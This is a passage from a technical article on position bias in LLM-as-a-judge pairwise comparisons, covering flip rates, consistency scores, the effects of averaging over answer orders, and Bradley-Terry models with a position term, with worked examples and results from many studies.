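Cai and colleagues collected a much larger set, 410,164 judgments from 21 judges. They took pairs of answers with human verdicts from three benchmarks (Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM) and showed every pair to every judge in both orders. They too found that position effects differ between judges in size and direction. They left out ties, which made up 6.6% to 11.1% of the judgments, and they note that ties can also depend on position.

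### What an unbalanced order costs

Cai and colleagues had both orders for every pair, so they could test the effect of discarding some of the data. For the five judges most sensitive to order, they kept all the judgments in one fixed order of the models and only 5% of those in the swapped order. A statistical model that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting held-out human verdicts. Statistical models with a position term for each judge stayed stable on all three benchmarks. They also stayed stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose the first slot 90% of the time.

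On Chatbot Arena, the researchers went further and reduced the number of swapped judgments to zero. The position term remained identifiable, unlike in the always-first failure, because the data covered 189 of the 190 possible pairs of models, and a fixed order over so many pairs still contains triangles. With no swapped pairs, however, identifying the position term depended entirely on the assumption of additivity.

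Yan simulated a similar case in which each pair met once and the lower-numbered option always had the advantage. Without a term for that advantage, the error in the scores grew quickly as the advantage increased, and adding more options didn't reduce it. The size of the advantage had little effect on the error when the model included the term.

Predicting human verdicts is only an indirect test, but in simulations the true position effects are known. Cai and colleagues simulated four judges, most with effects between 0.3 and 1.2 in size, and put the same option of each pair first 75% of the time. The typical error in b was 0.37 with 400 comparisons in total and 0.11 with 12,800. Setting b to zero gave an error of 0.68 however many comparisons there were.

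Identifiability guarantees that the error can shrink, but an unbalanced design can make it shrink slowly. With 200 calls for the pair in the running example, an even split gives the standard error of 0.20 for d mentioned earlier. With 190 calls with i first and 10 with i second, the standard error is 0.34, and nearly 90% of the variance comes from the ten calls in the rarer order. At that split, the analyst would need about three times as many calls to match the balanced design.

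Even a well-balanced design can fail to give a finite estimate, for instance when one option wins all its comparisons. Combining data from several judges can help when one of them has seen few pairs. Cai and colleagues prove that a judge with too few comparisons of its own can still be identifiable if the judges' scores vary along a few shared directions and the other judges' data determine those directions. With one shared ranking and one direction of disagreement, three suitably chosen comparisons could in principle be enough to identify that judge's scores and position effect. The estimates would then depend on the assumption that the judge's scores are a mixture of the other judges' scores.

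## Flip rates and consistency scores

Many studies show every pair in both orders but never fit a model to the answers. Instead, they count how often the answer changes and report a flip rate or a consistency score. The calculation is simple, but the results are easy to misread because they also depend on randomness and on which pairs the study includes.

### Five measures from one table

Suppose a chooser compares five pairs, twice in each order. Call the options in every pair i and j.

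| Pair | Choices with i first | Choices with j first | Pattern in the first calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i, i | i, i | i both times |
| 2 | i, i | j, j | First slot both times |
| 3 | i, j | j, j | First slot both times |
| 4 | j, j | j, j | j both times |
| 5 | j, j | i, i | Second slot both times |

Four of the five usual measures need only one call per pair in each order, while the fifth needs repeats of the same prompt. Let n be the number of pairs (here 5), f the number in which the first slot wins in both orders (2), and s the number in which the second slot wins in both orders (1).

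| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (f + s) / n | 60% |
| Position consistency | 1 − flip rate | 40% |
| First-slot rate | 1/2 + (f − s) / 2n | 60% |
| Preference fairness | (s − f) / n | −0.20 |
| Repetition stability | Share of the most common answer to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.95 |

Nine of the ten prompts get the same answer twice and score 1 for repetition stability. The prompt that lists i first for pair 3 gets two different answers and scores 0.5.

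*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) already used position consistency. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, added repetition stability and preference fairness. Their formula for preference fairness is longer than the one above. It multiplies s by the second slot's share of all flips, subtracts the same product for the first slot, and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. Since (s² − f²)/(s + f) equals s − f, the score simplifies to (s − f)/n. With two options and no ties, it equals 1 minus twice the first-slot rate. A positive score means a lean toward the second slot, which is the opposite of the sign convention for b.

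The names of these measures vary between papers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) uses "flip rate" for changes in verdict between repeats in one fixed order. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests models that judge mathematical proofs, reports a "consistency" score that isn't 1 minus the flip rate. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof in 85.0% of pairs when it came first, in 69.7% when it came second, and in 59.8% in both orders. Its consistency is 59.8 divided by 85.0, or 70.4%. This is the share of pairs judged correctly with the correct proof first that were also judged correctly after the order was swapped. These figures imply a flip rate of 35.1%, since the model picked the first slot in both orders for 25.2% of pairs and the second slot in both orders for 9.9%.

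### Subtracting the disagreement between repeats

A flip between two single calls may have nothing to do with order. In the running example, the chance that one call in each order gives different answers is

F = p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1) = 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58

Let R be the average of the two repeat rates given earlier, 18% with i first and 48% with i second:

R = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) = 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33

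Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only squares and a cross term:

F − R = p1² − 2·p1·p2 + p2² = (p1 − p2)² = 0.25

Repetition alone would therefore produce 33 of the 58 points. The other 25 are the square of the 50-point difference between p1 and p2 (0.5² = 0.25). A chooser that tosses a fair coin for every answer flips almost as often, 50% of the time, but its F − R is zero.

Over many pairs, the same subtraction gives the average of (p1 − p2)². In the five-pair table, comparing every call in one order with every call in the other gives an average flip rate of 50%. Subtracting the 10% disagreement rate between repeats leaves 40%, all from pairs 2 and 5. Pair 3 contributes nothing, although it counted as a flip in the first calls.

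The correction assumes that the calls are independent and that both rates compare the same number of calls. The number matters because four calls have more chances to disagree than two. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), for example, asked three closed models multiple-choice questions in four orderings. When it used two calls for both rates, reordering changed the answers about as often as repeating did for two of the models, and somewhat more often for the third.

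Repetition stability can serve as the missing baseline once it is converted to a disagreement rate. With two options and three trials per prompt, two repeats disagree at a rate of 2 × (1 − stability), so a stability of 0.85 means that repeats disagree 30% of the time.

The conversion changes how some results in *Judging the Judges* look. Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on answers from about 40 models, using the benchmarks MT-Bench and DevBench. They measured repetition stability at temperature 1, on a small subset with three trials per prompt. GPT-4o and o1-mini both flipped on 24% of MT-Bench pairs. GPT-4o's stability was 1.00, so almost none of its flips were random. o1-mini's stability was 0.90, which means repeats disagreed 20% of the time, leaving only 4 points of its flip rate to attribute to order. Shi and colleagues concluded from the generally high stability scores that position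 bias in capable judges is not random variation. That holds for GPT-4o, but randomness could explain most of o1-mini's flips.

A difference of four points is still not negligible, because it is the square of the typical shift in choice probabilities when the order is swapped. The square root of 0.04 is 0.20, so o1-mini's probabilities would typically shift by 20 percentage points. This figure is rough because the stability score comes from a subset, and the paper's text and appendix are inconsistent about which benchmark allowed ties.

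Shi and colleagues published the final version in December 2025, but their 15 main judges date from 2024 or earlier. *Reliability without Validity* reports comparable figures for 17 judges, including models from early 2026. Its judges ran at temperature 0, where hosted models still vary a little, and mostly had reasoning switched off or limited. Their average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers. The repeat column below shows the published self-consistency scores, converted as above.

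| Judge | Flips, MT-Bench | Repeats differ, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 1.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges but flipped more than any other on MT-Bench, so repeatable verdicts don't rule out position effects. For the two Claude models, verdicts differ more often between repeats of the same order than between the two orders. With single calls, only sampling error could produce this result, because F − R is an average of squares and can't be negative. The conversion may be slightly off because MT-Bench allows ties, or the flips may come from majority verdicts, which would have removed some of the randomness. Either way,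 the two columns show no sign of a large position effect in these models.

It is safer to measure the overall flip rate and the rate for repeats in the same way and report them together, as *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* does for its sorting tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 95% interval is 9.0% to 18.4% for the overall flip rate and 2.4% to 8.3% for repeats.

A study without repeats can still show a position effect if its flip rate is high enough. If a judge chooses randomly between two options, picking one with probability p, two verdicts will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. *Who Judges Matters* uses this ceiling to argue that randomness alone can't explain its 55.4% flip rate, or the 78.8% for one of its judges, Gemma. If ties count as a third answer, the ceiling rises to two thirds. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*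 (2025), Llama 3 8B changed its verdict on 76.2% of pairs, above both ceilings. The other two models were below both, at 44.4% and 25.3%, so their flip rates alone don't establish a position effect.

### Opposite leanings can cancel

The first-slot rate and the preference-fairness score both average signed differences, so opposite position effects can cancel out. If a chooser always takes the first slot on ten pairs and the second slot on ten others, its flip rate is 100%, but its first-slot rate is 50% and its fairness score is 0, the same as for a chooser that ignores order.

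Position bias can change direction with the quality of the options. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested several language models on résumés and colours and found that they favoured the first option when all the options were of high quality, but later options when quality was lower. In a dataset that mixes good and poor options, these biases could cancel out overall.

In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict on 25% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was swapped, about twice the 12% expected from its repetition stability of 0.94. The remaining 13 points correspond to a typical difference of 36 percentage points between the two orders in how often it chose a given answer. But its fairness score was only 0.02, so the flips favored each slot almost equally often. An analyst who saw only its 49% first-slot rate would have concluded that order hardly mattered.

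By contrast, a first-slot rate above or below one half guarantees some flips. With two options and no ties, the flip rate is at least twice the distance between the first-slot rate and one half. *OSCAR* reports that the judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B took the first slot in more than 99% of its judgments when the same answers appeared in both orders. By this bound, it must have flipped on more than 98% of pairs.

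Two figures in *Reliability without Validity* are inconsistent with the same bound. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate is 18.9%, so its first-slot rate should differ from one half by at most 0.095, but the published difference is 0.192. The ties that MT-Bench allows could explain this. If ties count in the total but not as first-slot wins, the first-slot rate falls below one half even without a position effect.

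Splitting the flips by direction avoids much of this confusion. *BayesJudge* does so for three judges of text summaries:

| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

If the flips were random, the two slots would win about equally often. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, the guide to an R package, recommends an exact test of whether they do. DeepSeek V4 Flash has the least lopsided split, 68 against 38, but even a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 200 times if the verdicts were independent. The test can show a lean toward one slot, but it can't rule out opposite leanings that cancel out.

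### The same chooser on different pairs

Flip rates also depend on how evenly matched the options are. A chooser with no randomness and a position effect of b = 1 picks i in the first slot whenever d + 1 is positive, and in the second slot whenever d − 1 is positive, so its answer flips exactly when the gap d lies between −1 and 1. It flips on 25% of pairs if the gaps in a study are spread evenly from −4 to 4, and on 50% if they are spread evenly from −2 to 2, even though the position effect is the same. In both studies, the chooser favours one option in almost every pair that flips.

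Subtracting the repeat disagreement doesn't solve this problem. Here is the chooser from the running example, with its position effect of 1.301 and its randomness, on pairs with different gaps:

| Preference gap d | Flip rate | Repeats differ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4% | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| 0.896 | 58.0% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 34.4% | 25.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 14.4% | 2.0% |

With a gap of 3, the position effect is barely visible, although b hasn't changed. The probability of choosing i is close to 1 in both orders, so it can differ only slightly between them.

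Real benchmarks differ in the same way. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. This may be because these two judges usually identify the correct answer, so the gaps between answers on JudgeBench are large for them.

Shi and colleagues found that consistency rises strongly with the difference in quality between two answers. Part of that relationship comes from their method, because they measured the difference by how far an answer's win rate was from one half and counted every flip as half a win. A judge that flipped on every pair would give every answer a win rate of one half, so it would appear to be comparing answers of equal quality.

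The type of task can affect flip rates even more than the closeness of the pairs. In additional tests by Shi and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout had a position consistency of 0.79 on MT-Bench but only 0.12 on DevBench. On DevBench, its repetition stability was 0.98 and its fairness score was 0.88, so essentially all of its flips favored the second slot. Two judges' flip rates are therefore hard to compare unless both judged the same pairs.

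### How flips shrank a measured preference

Flips can also hide a preference in studies that aren't about position. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported that language models choose descriptions written by language models over those written by people, and that they do this much more often than human judges. They called this AI–AI bias. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, compared descriptions of products, research papers and films, and saw each pair in both orders.

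Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published counts to test whether models favour their own writing in particular. For 27 runs, the records also include how often the chooser took the first text. That share ranged from 10.9%, for GPT-3.5 on film summaries by GPT-4, to 92.3%, for Llama 3.1 70B on product descriptions by Mixtral.

Żatuchin treats an item as decided by position if the same slot won in both orders. The share of such items ranged from 0.08 to 0.84, with a median of 0.40. Because each item usually had just one call in each order, this share is an ordinary flip rate and includes random disagreement. By this measure, position would decide 58% of items in the running example. The film runs suggest that results were sometimes quite unstable. GPT-3.5 made one set of comparisons twice on the same day, and its first-slot rate was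 11% in one run and 49% in the other.

Each flipped item gives one win to the model's text and one to the human's, so flips pull the overall share toward one half. If c is the model text's share among the items that did not flip, its overall share is

F/2 + (1 − F)·c

The largest distortion in the comparison of models' own texts with others' occurred when Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions against human ones. It flipped on 72% of items and chose its own text in 63% of trials. Żatuchin writes that position lowered this share from 83%.

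The starting figure looks wrong. Żatuchin also reports that Llama's share was 0.195 below the average of the other models that judged the same descriptions, which puts their average at about 0.83. Solving the formula for Llama's judgments gives (0.63 − 0.36)/0.28, or about 0.96. The same calculation gives about 0.94 for the other models, which flipped on only 26% of items.

Judging by the overall shares, Llama seems to like its own descriptions much less than other models did, but the items with stable answers show almost no difference. Żatuchin calculated the difference directly as 0.019 in favour of Llama's own text. The 96% covers only the 28% of items that did not flip, so it does not estimate Llama's preference over the whole set.

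Across the 27 runs, removing the flipped items changed the share for the model's text by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most. Żatuchin detected no preference among models for their own writing, before or after the removal. The broader preference for model-written text remained.

### What to report together

A study with one call in each order can publish four counts, from which readers can compute every single-call measure themselves. In the running example, the expected shares are:

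| Result of one call in each order | Share |
|---|---|
| i both times | 36% |
| j both times | 6% |
| First slot both times | 54% |
| Second slot both times | 4% |

The first and third rows add up to p1 = 90%, and the first and fourth to p2 = 40%. The last two add up to the flip rate of 58%, and their difference gives a fairness score of −0.50. These counts should come with:

- the rate at which repeats disagree in each order (here 18% and 48%), from the same number of calls and at the same temperature
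- the number of pairs and how the study selected them, with separate results for each task and for close and lopsided pairs
- the number of ties and invalid answers, and how the formulas treat them

*Reliability without Validity* proposes a shorter minimum set of measures, consisting of the distance between the first-slot rate and one half and the agreement between at least three repeats. When repeats agree very closely, the distance must be below 0.10. A judge that always picks the first slot on half the pairs and the second slot on the other half would pass this check despite flipping on every pair, so the minimum should also include the flip rate.

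The number of invalid answers can matter as much as any score. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest position consistency of the 15 main judges on DevBench, at 0.92, but it failed to give a usable verdict in 96% of cases.

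## Averaging over the two orders

Flip rates describe how much order matters, but a study usually also needs one figure for the preference itself. The common ways of combining two orders give anything from 65% to 86% for the running example:

| Procedure | Calculation | Share for i |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (90% + 40%) / 2 | 65% |
| Average the log-odds | (2.197 − 0.405) / 2 = 0.896 | 71% |
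| Keep verdicts that agree, count the rest as ties worth half a win | 36% + 58% / 2 | 65% |
| Keep verdicts that agree, toss a coin for the rest | 36% + 58% / 2 | 65% |
| Keep verdicts that agree, discard the rest | 36% / (36% + 6%) | 85.7% |

Three of the five procedures estimate the same quantity. If a tie counts as half a win, an option scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one and 0 if it wins in neither, which is the average of the two verdicts. Tossing a coin gives the same result in the long run, but in this example it nearly triples the variance.

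### How studies combine the orders

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the two probabilities for each pair before fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts of several judges. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias in language models, averages the shares from both orders to "marginalize out positional bias". Pooling equal numbers of answers from the two orders has the same effect.

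*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) averages over four prompts that vary both the order and the labels. In the earlier label example, this method would give 67.9%. That is closer to 71% than the two-prompt average is, because the slot and label effects partly cancel within two of the four prompts.

Other studies check whether both orders give the same winner. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only if they do and counts the remaining pairs as ties. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) has a judge compare candidate solutions to a problem and picks a winner at random when the two orders disagree. Picking at random makes sense in a tournament, which must have a winner, but it only adds noise when the aim is to measure a preference.

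Graded verdicts keep some of the information that is lost when opposite win-or-lose verdicts average to a tie. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a judge choose between five verdicts, scored from 1 (the first answer is significantly better) to 0 (the second is). Suppose the judge finds an answer significantly better in one order and slightly worse in the other. The average is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, which still favors that answer, whereas win-or-lose verdicts would give a tie.

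### The average favours the right option

Under the additive model, the averaged probability for i is above one half exactly when the chooser prefers i. The proof takes three steps:

- The average of p1 and p2 is above one half when p1 > 1 − p2.
- The left side is the chance that i wins from the first slot, with log-odds d + b. The right side is the chance that j wins from the first slot, with log-odds b − d.
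- A higher probability means higher log-odds, so the condition is d + b > b − d, which simplifies to d > 0.

The proof works for any value of b, even if b differs from pair to pair. It also works for Thurstone's model, because it needs only a rising curve that treats the two options symmetrically.

Averaging over the two orders assumes that the first slot helps both options in a pair equally. If the first slot added 2 to the log-odds of i but only 1 to those of j, an indifferent chooser would take i 88% of the time when i came first and 27% when it came second. The average would be 57%, and the analyst would wrongly report a preference for i. Averaging the log-odds would lead to the same error.

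### It understates the strength

Cai and colleagues derive the exact relation between the averaged probability (here 65%) and the probability without a position effect (71%). With D = tanh(b/2) and U = tanh(d/2), the averaged probability's distance from one half is the position-free distance multiplied by

(1 − D²) / (1 − D²U²)

Here D is 0.572 and U is 0.420, so the factor is 0.714. It reduces the lead over one half from 21 percentage points to 15.

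On the log-odds scale, the loss depends on the size of the gap. These are the results for a chooser with the same position effect of 1.301:

| Preference gap d | Log-odds of the averaged probability | Part of d that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.339 | 68% |
| 0.896 | 0.619 | 69% |
| 2 | 1.491 | 75% |
| 3 | 2.389 | 80% |

Because the loss is uneven, the averaged gaps are no longer additive. In the triangle used earlier, i leads j by 0.896 and j leads k by 0.5. The averaged log-odds for those two pairs sum to 0.958, but the averaged log-odds of i over k are 0.996. Cai and colleagues prove that, with a nonzero position effect and a triangle of comparisons, almost no set of scores gives averaged probabilities that a Bradley-Terry model can fit exactly. They add that the misfit can be small, as it is here, and that the averaged data often behave like the true scores on a compressed scale.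 If b is the same for every pair, a larger gap still gives a larger average, so averaging preserves the order of the strengths.

A more serious problem arises when b differs between pairs. Compare these two:

| | Preference gap d | Position effect b | Probability when first | Probability when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| Pair 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |

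The averages suggest that the preference in pair 2 is stronger, although its gap is only half as large. The same reversal can happen between two choosers, so averaged shares are a poor way to compare how strongly different models prefer something.

Position effects differ between kinds of material. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, in both orders. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases with the school texts but in 3% with the essays. A change of direction alone would not affect the shrinkage, which is the same for b and −b, but this result shows that a position effect measured on one task may not carry over to another.

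### When the probabilities are close to 0 or 1

Averaging the log-odds avoids the shrinkage, but it works badly when a share is close to 0 or 1. If the chooser takes i in all 20 calls with i first, the estimated log-odds for that order are infinite. A common fix is to add half a count to each outcome, but then the estimate depends on the number of calls even when the shares are the same. With 20 out of 20 in one order and 8 out of 20 in the other, the estimate of d is 1.66. With 100 out of 100 and 40 out of 100, it is 2.45.

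Token probabilities avoid infinite values, but small differences between them can still have large effects. Suppose the model gives i a probability of 0.99 in the first slot and 0.04 in the second. Averaging the log-odds gives 67%. If the first probability were 0.999, the log-odds average would give 87%, while the average of the probabilities would rise only from 51.5% to 52%. The log-odds average is right if the logistic model holds at such extreme probabilities, which is hard to check.

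Such cases are common in some data. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had language models decide which of two texts was more relevant to a search query. In about 75% of the pairs where the two orders gave contradictory answers, the model's confidence was above 0.95 both times. If that confidence is the probability of the chosen answer, b is above 2.94 for these pairs, and the log-odds of the averaged probability are less than a fifth of the preference gap when that gap is small.

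An average close to one half can therefore hide a large position effect. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), models had to say which of two sentences was stereotypical. The base versions of three Qwen models looked neutral on average because they answered almost entirely by position. gpt-oss-20B identified the stereotypical sentence with an average probability of 0.816, and the two orders differed by only 0.019. Publishing the difference between the orders next to the average lets readers see which case applies. A model that always picks the same slot may or may not be indifferent between the options.

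### Keeping only the verdicts that agree

Suppose the chooser answers once in each order, and the two answers are independent draws. It takes i both times with probability p1·p2 and j both times with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Among the pairs of calls that agree, the odds of i are therefore

[p1 / (1 − p1)] × [p2 / (1 − p2)] = e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

The position effect cancels exactly, but the preference gap, d, is counted twice. In the running example, the odds are 9 × 2/3 = 6, which is a share of 85.7%, and the log-odds are 1.792. Using that share as the measure of preference makes a moderate preference look strong. Halving the log-odds recovers d, which is 0.896.

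The halved estimate is somewhat less precise than averaging the log-odds from the two orders. With 100 calls in each order, paired at random, about 42 pairs agree, and the standard error of d is about 0.22. Averaging the log-odds uses all 200 calls and gives a standard error of 0.20. The doubling is exact only if the curve is logistic and the draws are independent. The draws are not independent if both calls in a pair use the same wording and some wordings favour i. At temperature zero, the agreeing verdicts on a single pair of items all go the same way.

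Counting disagreements as ties avoids the doubling if each tie counts as half a win. Some analysts instead use Roger Davidson's model, which treats a tie as a third outcome, but the doubling remains in that model. Its log-odds of a win for i against a win for j equal the difference in their scores, and the probability of a tie is a fixed multiple of the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. In the example, the shares are 36% for i, 6% for j and 58% for ties, so the fitted gap is again ln(0.36/0.06) = 1.792. The multiple is 0.58/√(0.36 × 0.06) = 3.95.

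This multiple equals e^b + e^(−b), whatever the preference gap. So if b is constant, the verdicts fit Davidson's model perfectly, but with every score doubled. An analyst would read the tie parameter as the chooser's tendency to find options equally good, when it reflects the size of the position effect, and could not detect this mistake or the doubling by checking the fit.

### Why the discarded verdicts matter

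When two calls disagree, each option has won once, so discarding these pairs raises the share of whichever option is ahead. An analyst who discards them and reports 85.7% implicitly treats the missing verdicts as missing at random, which assumes that the discarded pairs would have favoured i as often as the others did.

Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the order also leaves data that come mostly from easy comparisons. In the data from Brocai and Becker, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of pairs of school texts that teachers had rated far apart, but for only 66% of pairs rated close together. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 46% and 9%.

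Suppose an option leads one rival by 3 and trails another by 0.5, with the usual position effect of 1.301. It would win 67% of its comparisons against the two rivals if there were no position effect, and averaging the two orders gives the same figure. Discarding cases where the two orders disagree keeps 84% of the verdicts against the weaker rival but 36% of those against the stronger one, which raises the option's win rate to 78%. Fitting a model to the separate pairs and halving the scores would correct this if enough verdicts remain for each pair.

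In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five models that compare edited images. Swapping the images changed up to 60.9% of a judge's verdicts, while repeating the same question changed between 1.0% and 10.5%. Discarding the comparisons where the two orders disagreed would have kept only about 39% of the most affected judge's comparisons.

Averaging over the two orders can recover a usable ranking even from a judge whose verdicts often change with the order. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of all school-text pairs, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ratings when Brocai and Becker used both orders. GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs, reached 0.69. Gemma's consistent verdicts on texts far apart in quality were enough to rank most of the texts, although they gave little information about how to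 rank those in the middle.

### How shrinkage makes judges look unreliable

Shrinkage matters most when a study compares judges. Some ranking methods give each judge a sensitivity, γ, which measures how strongly the judge responds to a difference in quality. If two answers differ in quality by x, the judge's preference gap is γx. Analysts often take a low γ as a sign of an unreliable judge. *OSCAR*, published in September 2026, examines how leaving position out of the model affects γ.

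If a judge sees both orders equally often, the log-odds of its averaged probability rise with quality at the rate

γ × [1 − V / (m(1 − m))]

where m is the averaged probability and V is the variance between the two orders. When the answers are equally good, m is one half. The probabilities in the two orders then differ by D, the judge's net preference for the first slot, so V is D²/4 and the rate is γ(1 − D²).

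A judge that takes the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity is 36% of the true value. For the chooser in the running example, the formula gives the remaining share of the gap as 1 − 0.572² = 67%. The actual share is 0.619/0.896 = 69%, slightly higher because the formula is exact only for very small gaps.

Balancing the orders still helps. With balanced orders, a small position effect b reduces the fitted sensitivity by about b²/4, or 1% for b = 0.2. An unbalanced design can reduce it much more. In a calculation with b = 1, showing the better answer first in 40% of comparisons reduced the fitted sensitivity from 1 to 0.53, compared with about 0.79 from the formula for balanced orders.

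#### The test on held-out questions

*OSCAR* uses 65,208 published judgments from four datasets. It tests the formula on one of these datasets, In-House, in which 18 judges compared answers from 45 models to 990 questions. The researchers estimated each judge's position effect and the models' quality scores from 594 questions. On 198 other questions, they estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, first ignoring position and then including the position effect estimated from the 594 questions. The formula predicts that the ratio of the two sensitivities is 1 − D².

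Three judges had a sensitivity of zero in one of the fits, which left 15 with a usable ratio. Five of them show the range:

| Judge | D | Predicted ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Across the 15 judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios had a correlation of 0.99, and the observed ratios were 3% higher on average. Adding position raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 judges, but the 95% interval for the increase excluded zero for only six.

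The close match is partly expected, because both sensitivities come from the same judgments and the formula follows from the model. The test still shows that the approximation works for realistic differences in quality and that position effects estimated on one set of questions carry over to another, but it can't show that the higher sensitivities are the true ones.

*OSCAR* also tests averaging on the answers that judges saw in both orders. After averaging, the median judge's sensitivity was 93% of its value in the model with position. Most judges therefore lost little, but Llama 4 Scout kept only 54% and Gemma 3n E4B 71%. These ratios are somewhat rough because the averaged fit used 64% of the records, while the fit with position used all of them.

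#### What changed when the model included position

The four datasets also show how much position matters for prediction and for choosing judges. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual verdict, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.69.

| Dataset | Judges | Log loss without position | Log loss with position | Judges in the bottom three both times |
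|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 18 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 2 |
| MT-Bench | 20 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 3 |

Adding position reduced the log loss by 14% to 23%, far more than adding answer length or whether the judge and the answer came from the same model family. This shows that position helps predict verdicts. It is weaker evidence that the estimated preferences are better, since a model could accurately predict a tendency to pick the first answer and still get the preferences wrong.

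The last column compares the three judges with the lowest sensitivity in each fit. On three of the four datasets, adding position changed which three judges someone would drop for low sensitivity. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral 8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges, and its sensitivity on a common scale rose from 0.014 to 0.604. But a judge that almost always picks the first answer gives little evidence of any other preference, and in the held-out test on In-House, Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B both had a sensitivity of zero after the adjustment.

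On MT-Bench, the fit without position ranked claude-v1 first of six models. The fit with position ranked GPT-4 first, and its whole ranking matched one based on 1,689 human votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the two fits differ only in how they order the top two models. Including position also made the scores slightly better at predicting human votes (log loss of 0.560, compared with 0.569). Both results use a fit that ignored position as the baseline, so they don't show that averaging the orders would have put claude-v1 first.

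Simulations can compare the estimates with known true values. *OSCAR* simulated five judges with position effects, a bias toward longer answers, and a bias toward their own model family. The longer answer came first in 85% of cases. Without terms for these three effects, 95% confidence intervals contained the true win probability only 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With all three terms, they contained it between 94.4% and 95.2% of the time.

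## Fitting Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models with a position term

The alternative to averaging is to keep the two orders separate and estimate the position effect together with the scores. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver published the standard way to do this for Bradley-Terry models in 1977. Any logistic regression program can run it, so the hard parts are coding the data correctly and recognizing meaningless estimates.

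### The Davidson-Beaver model

Davidson and Beaver multiply the worth of whichever option comes first by a constant, γ. If i comes first, the chooser takes it with probability

γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j)

In the running example, the odds of winning from the first slot are 9 for i and 1.5 for j. Multiplying these odds cancels the worths and leaves γ² = 13.5, so γ = 3.67. Dividing them cancels γ and leaves a squared worth ratio of 6, so i has 2.45 times the worth of j. The logarithms of 3.67 and 2.45 are b = 1.301 and d = 0.896, because multiplying the odds by a factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-odds.

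An additive model would instead add a fixed number of percentage points to the first option's probability of being chosen. Because that probability can't exceed 100%, the largest possible position effect would depend on the options. According to Mattos and Ramos in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (2021), Davidson and Beaver discussed several advantages of the multiplicative form. The one Mattos and Ramos stress is that the order parameter doesn't depend on the worths, so an analyst can choose its prior separately.

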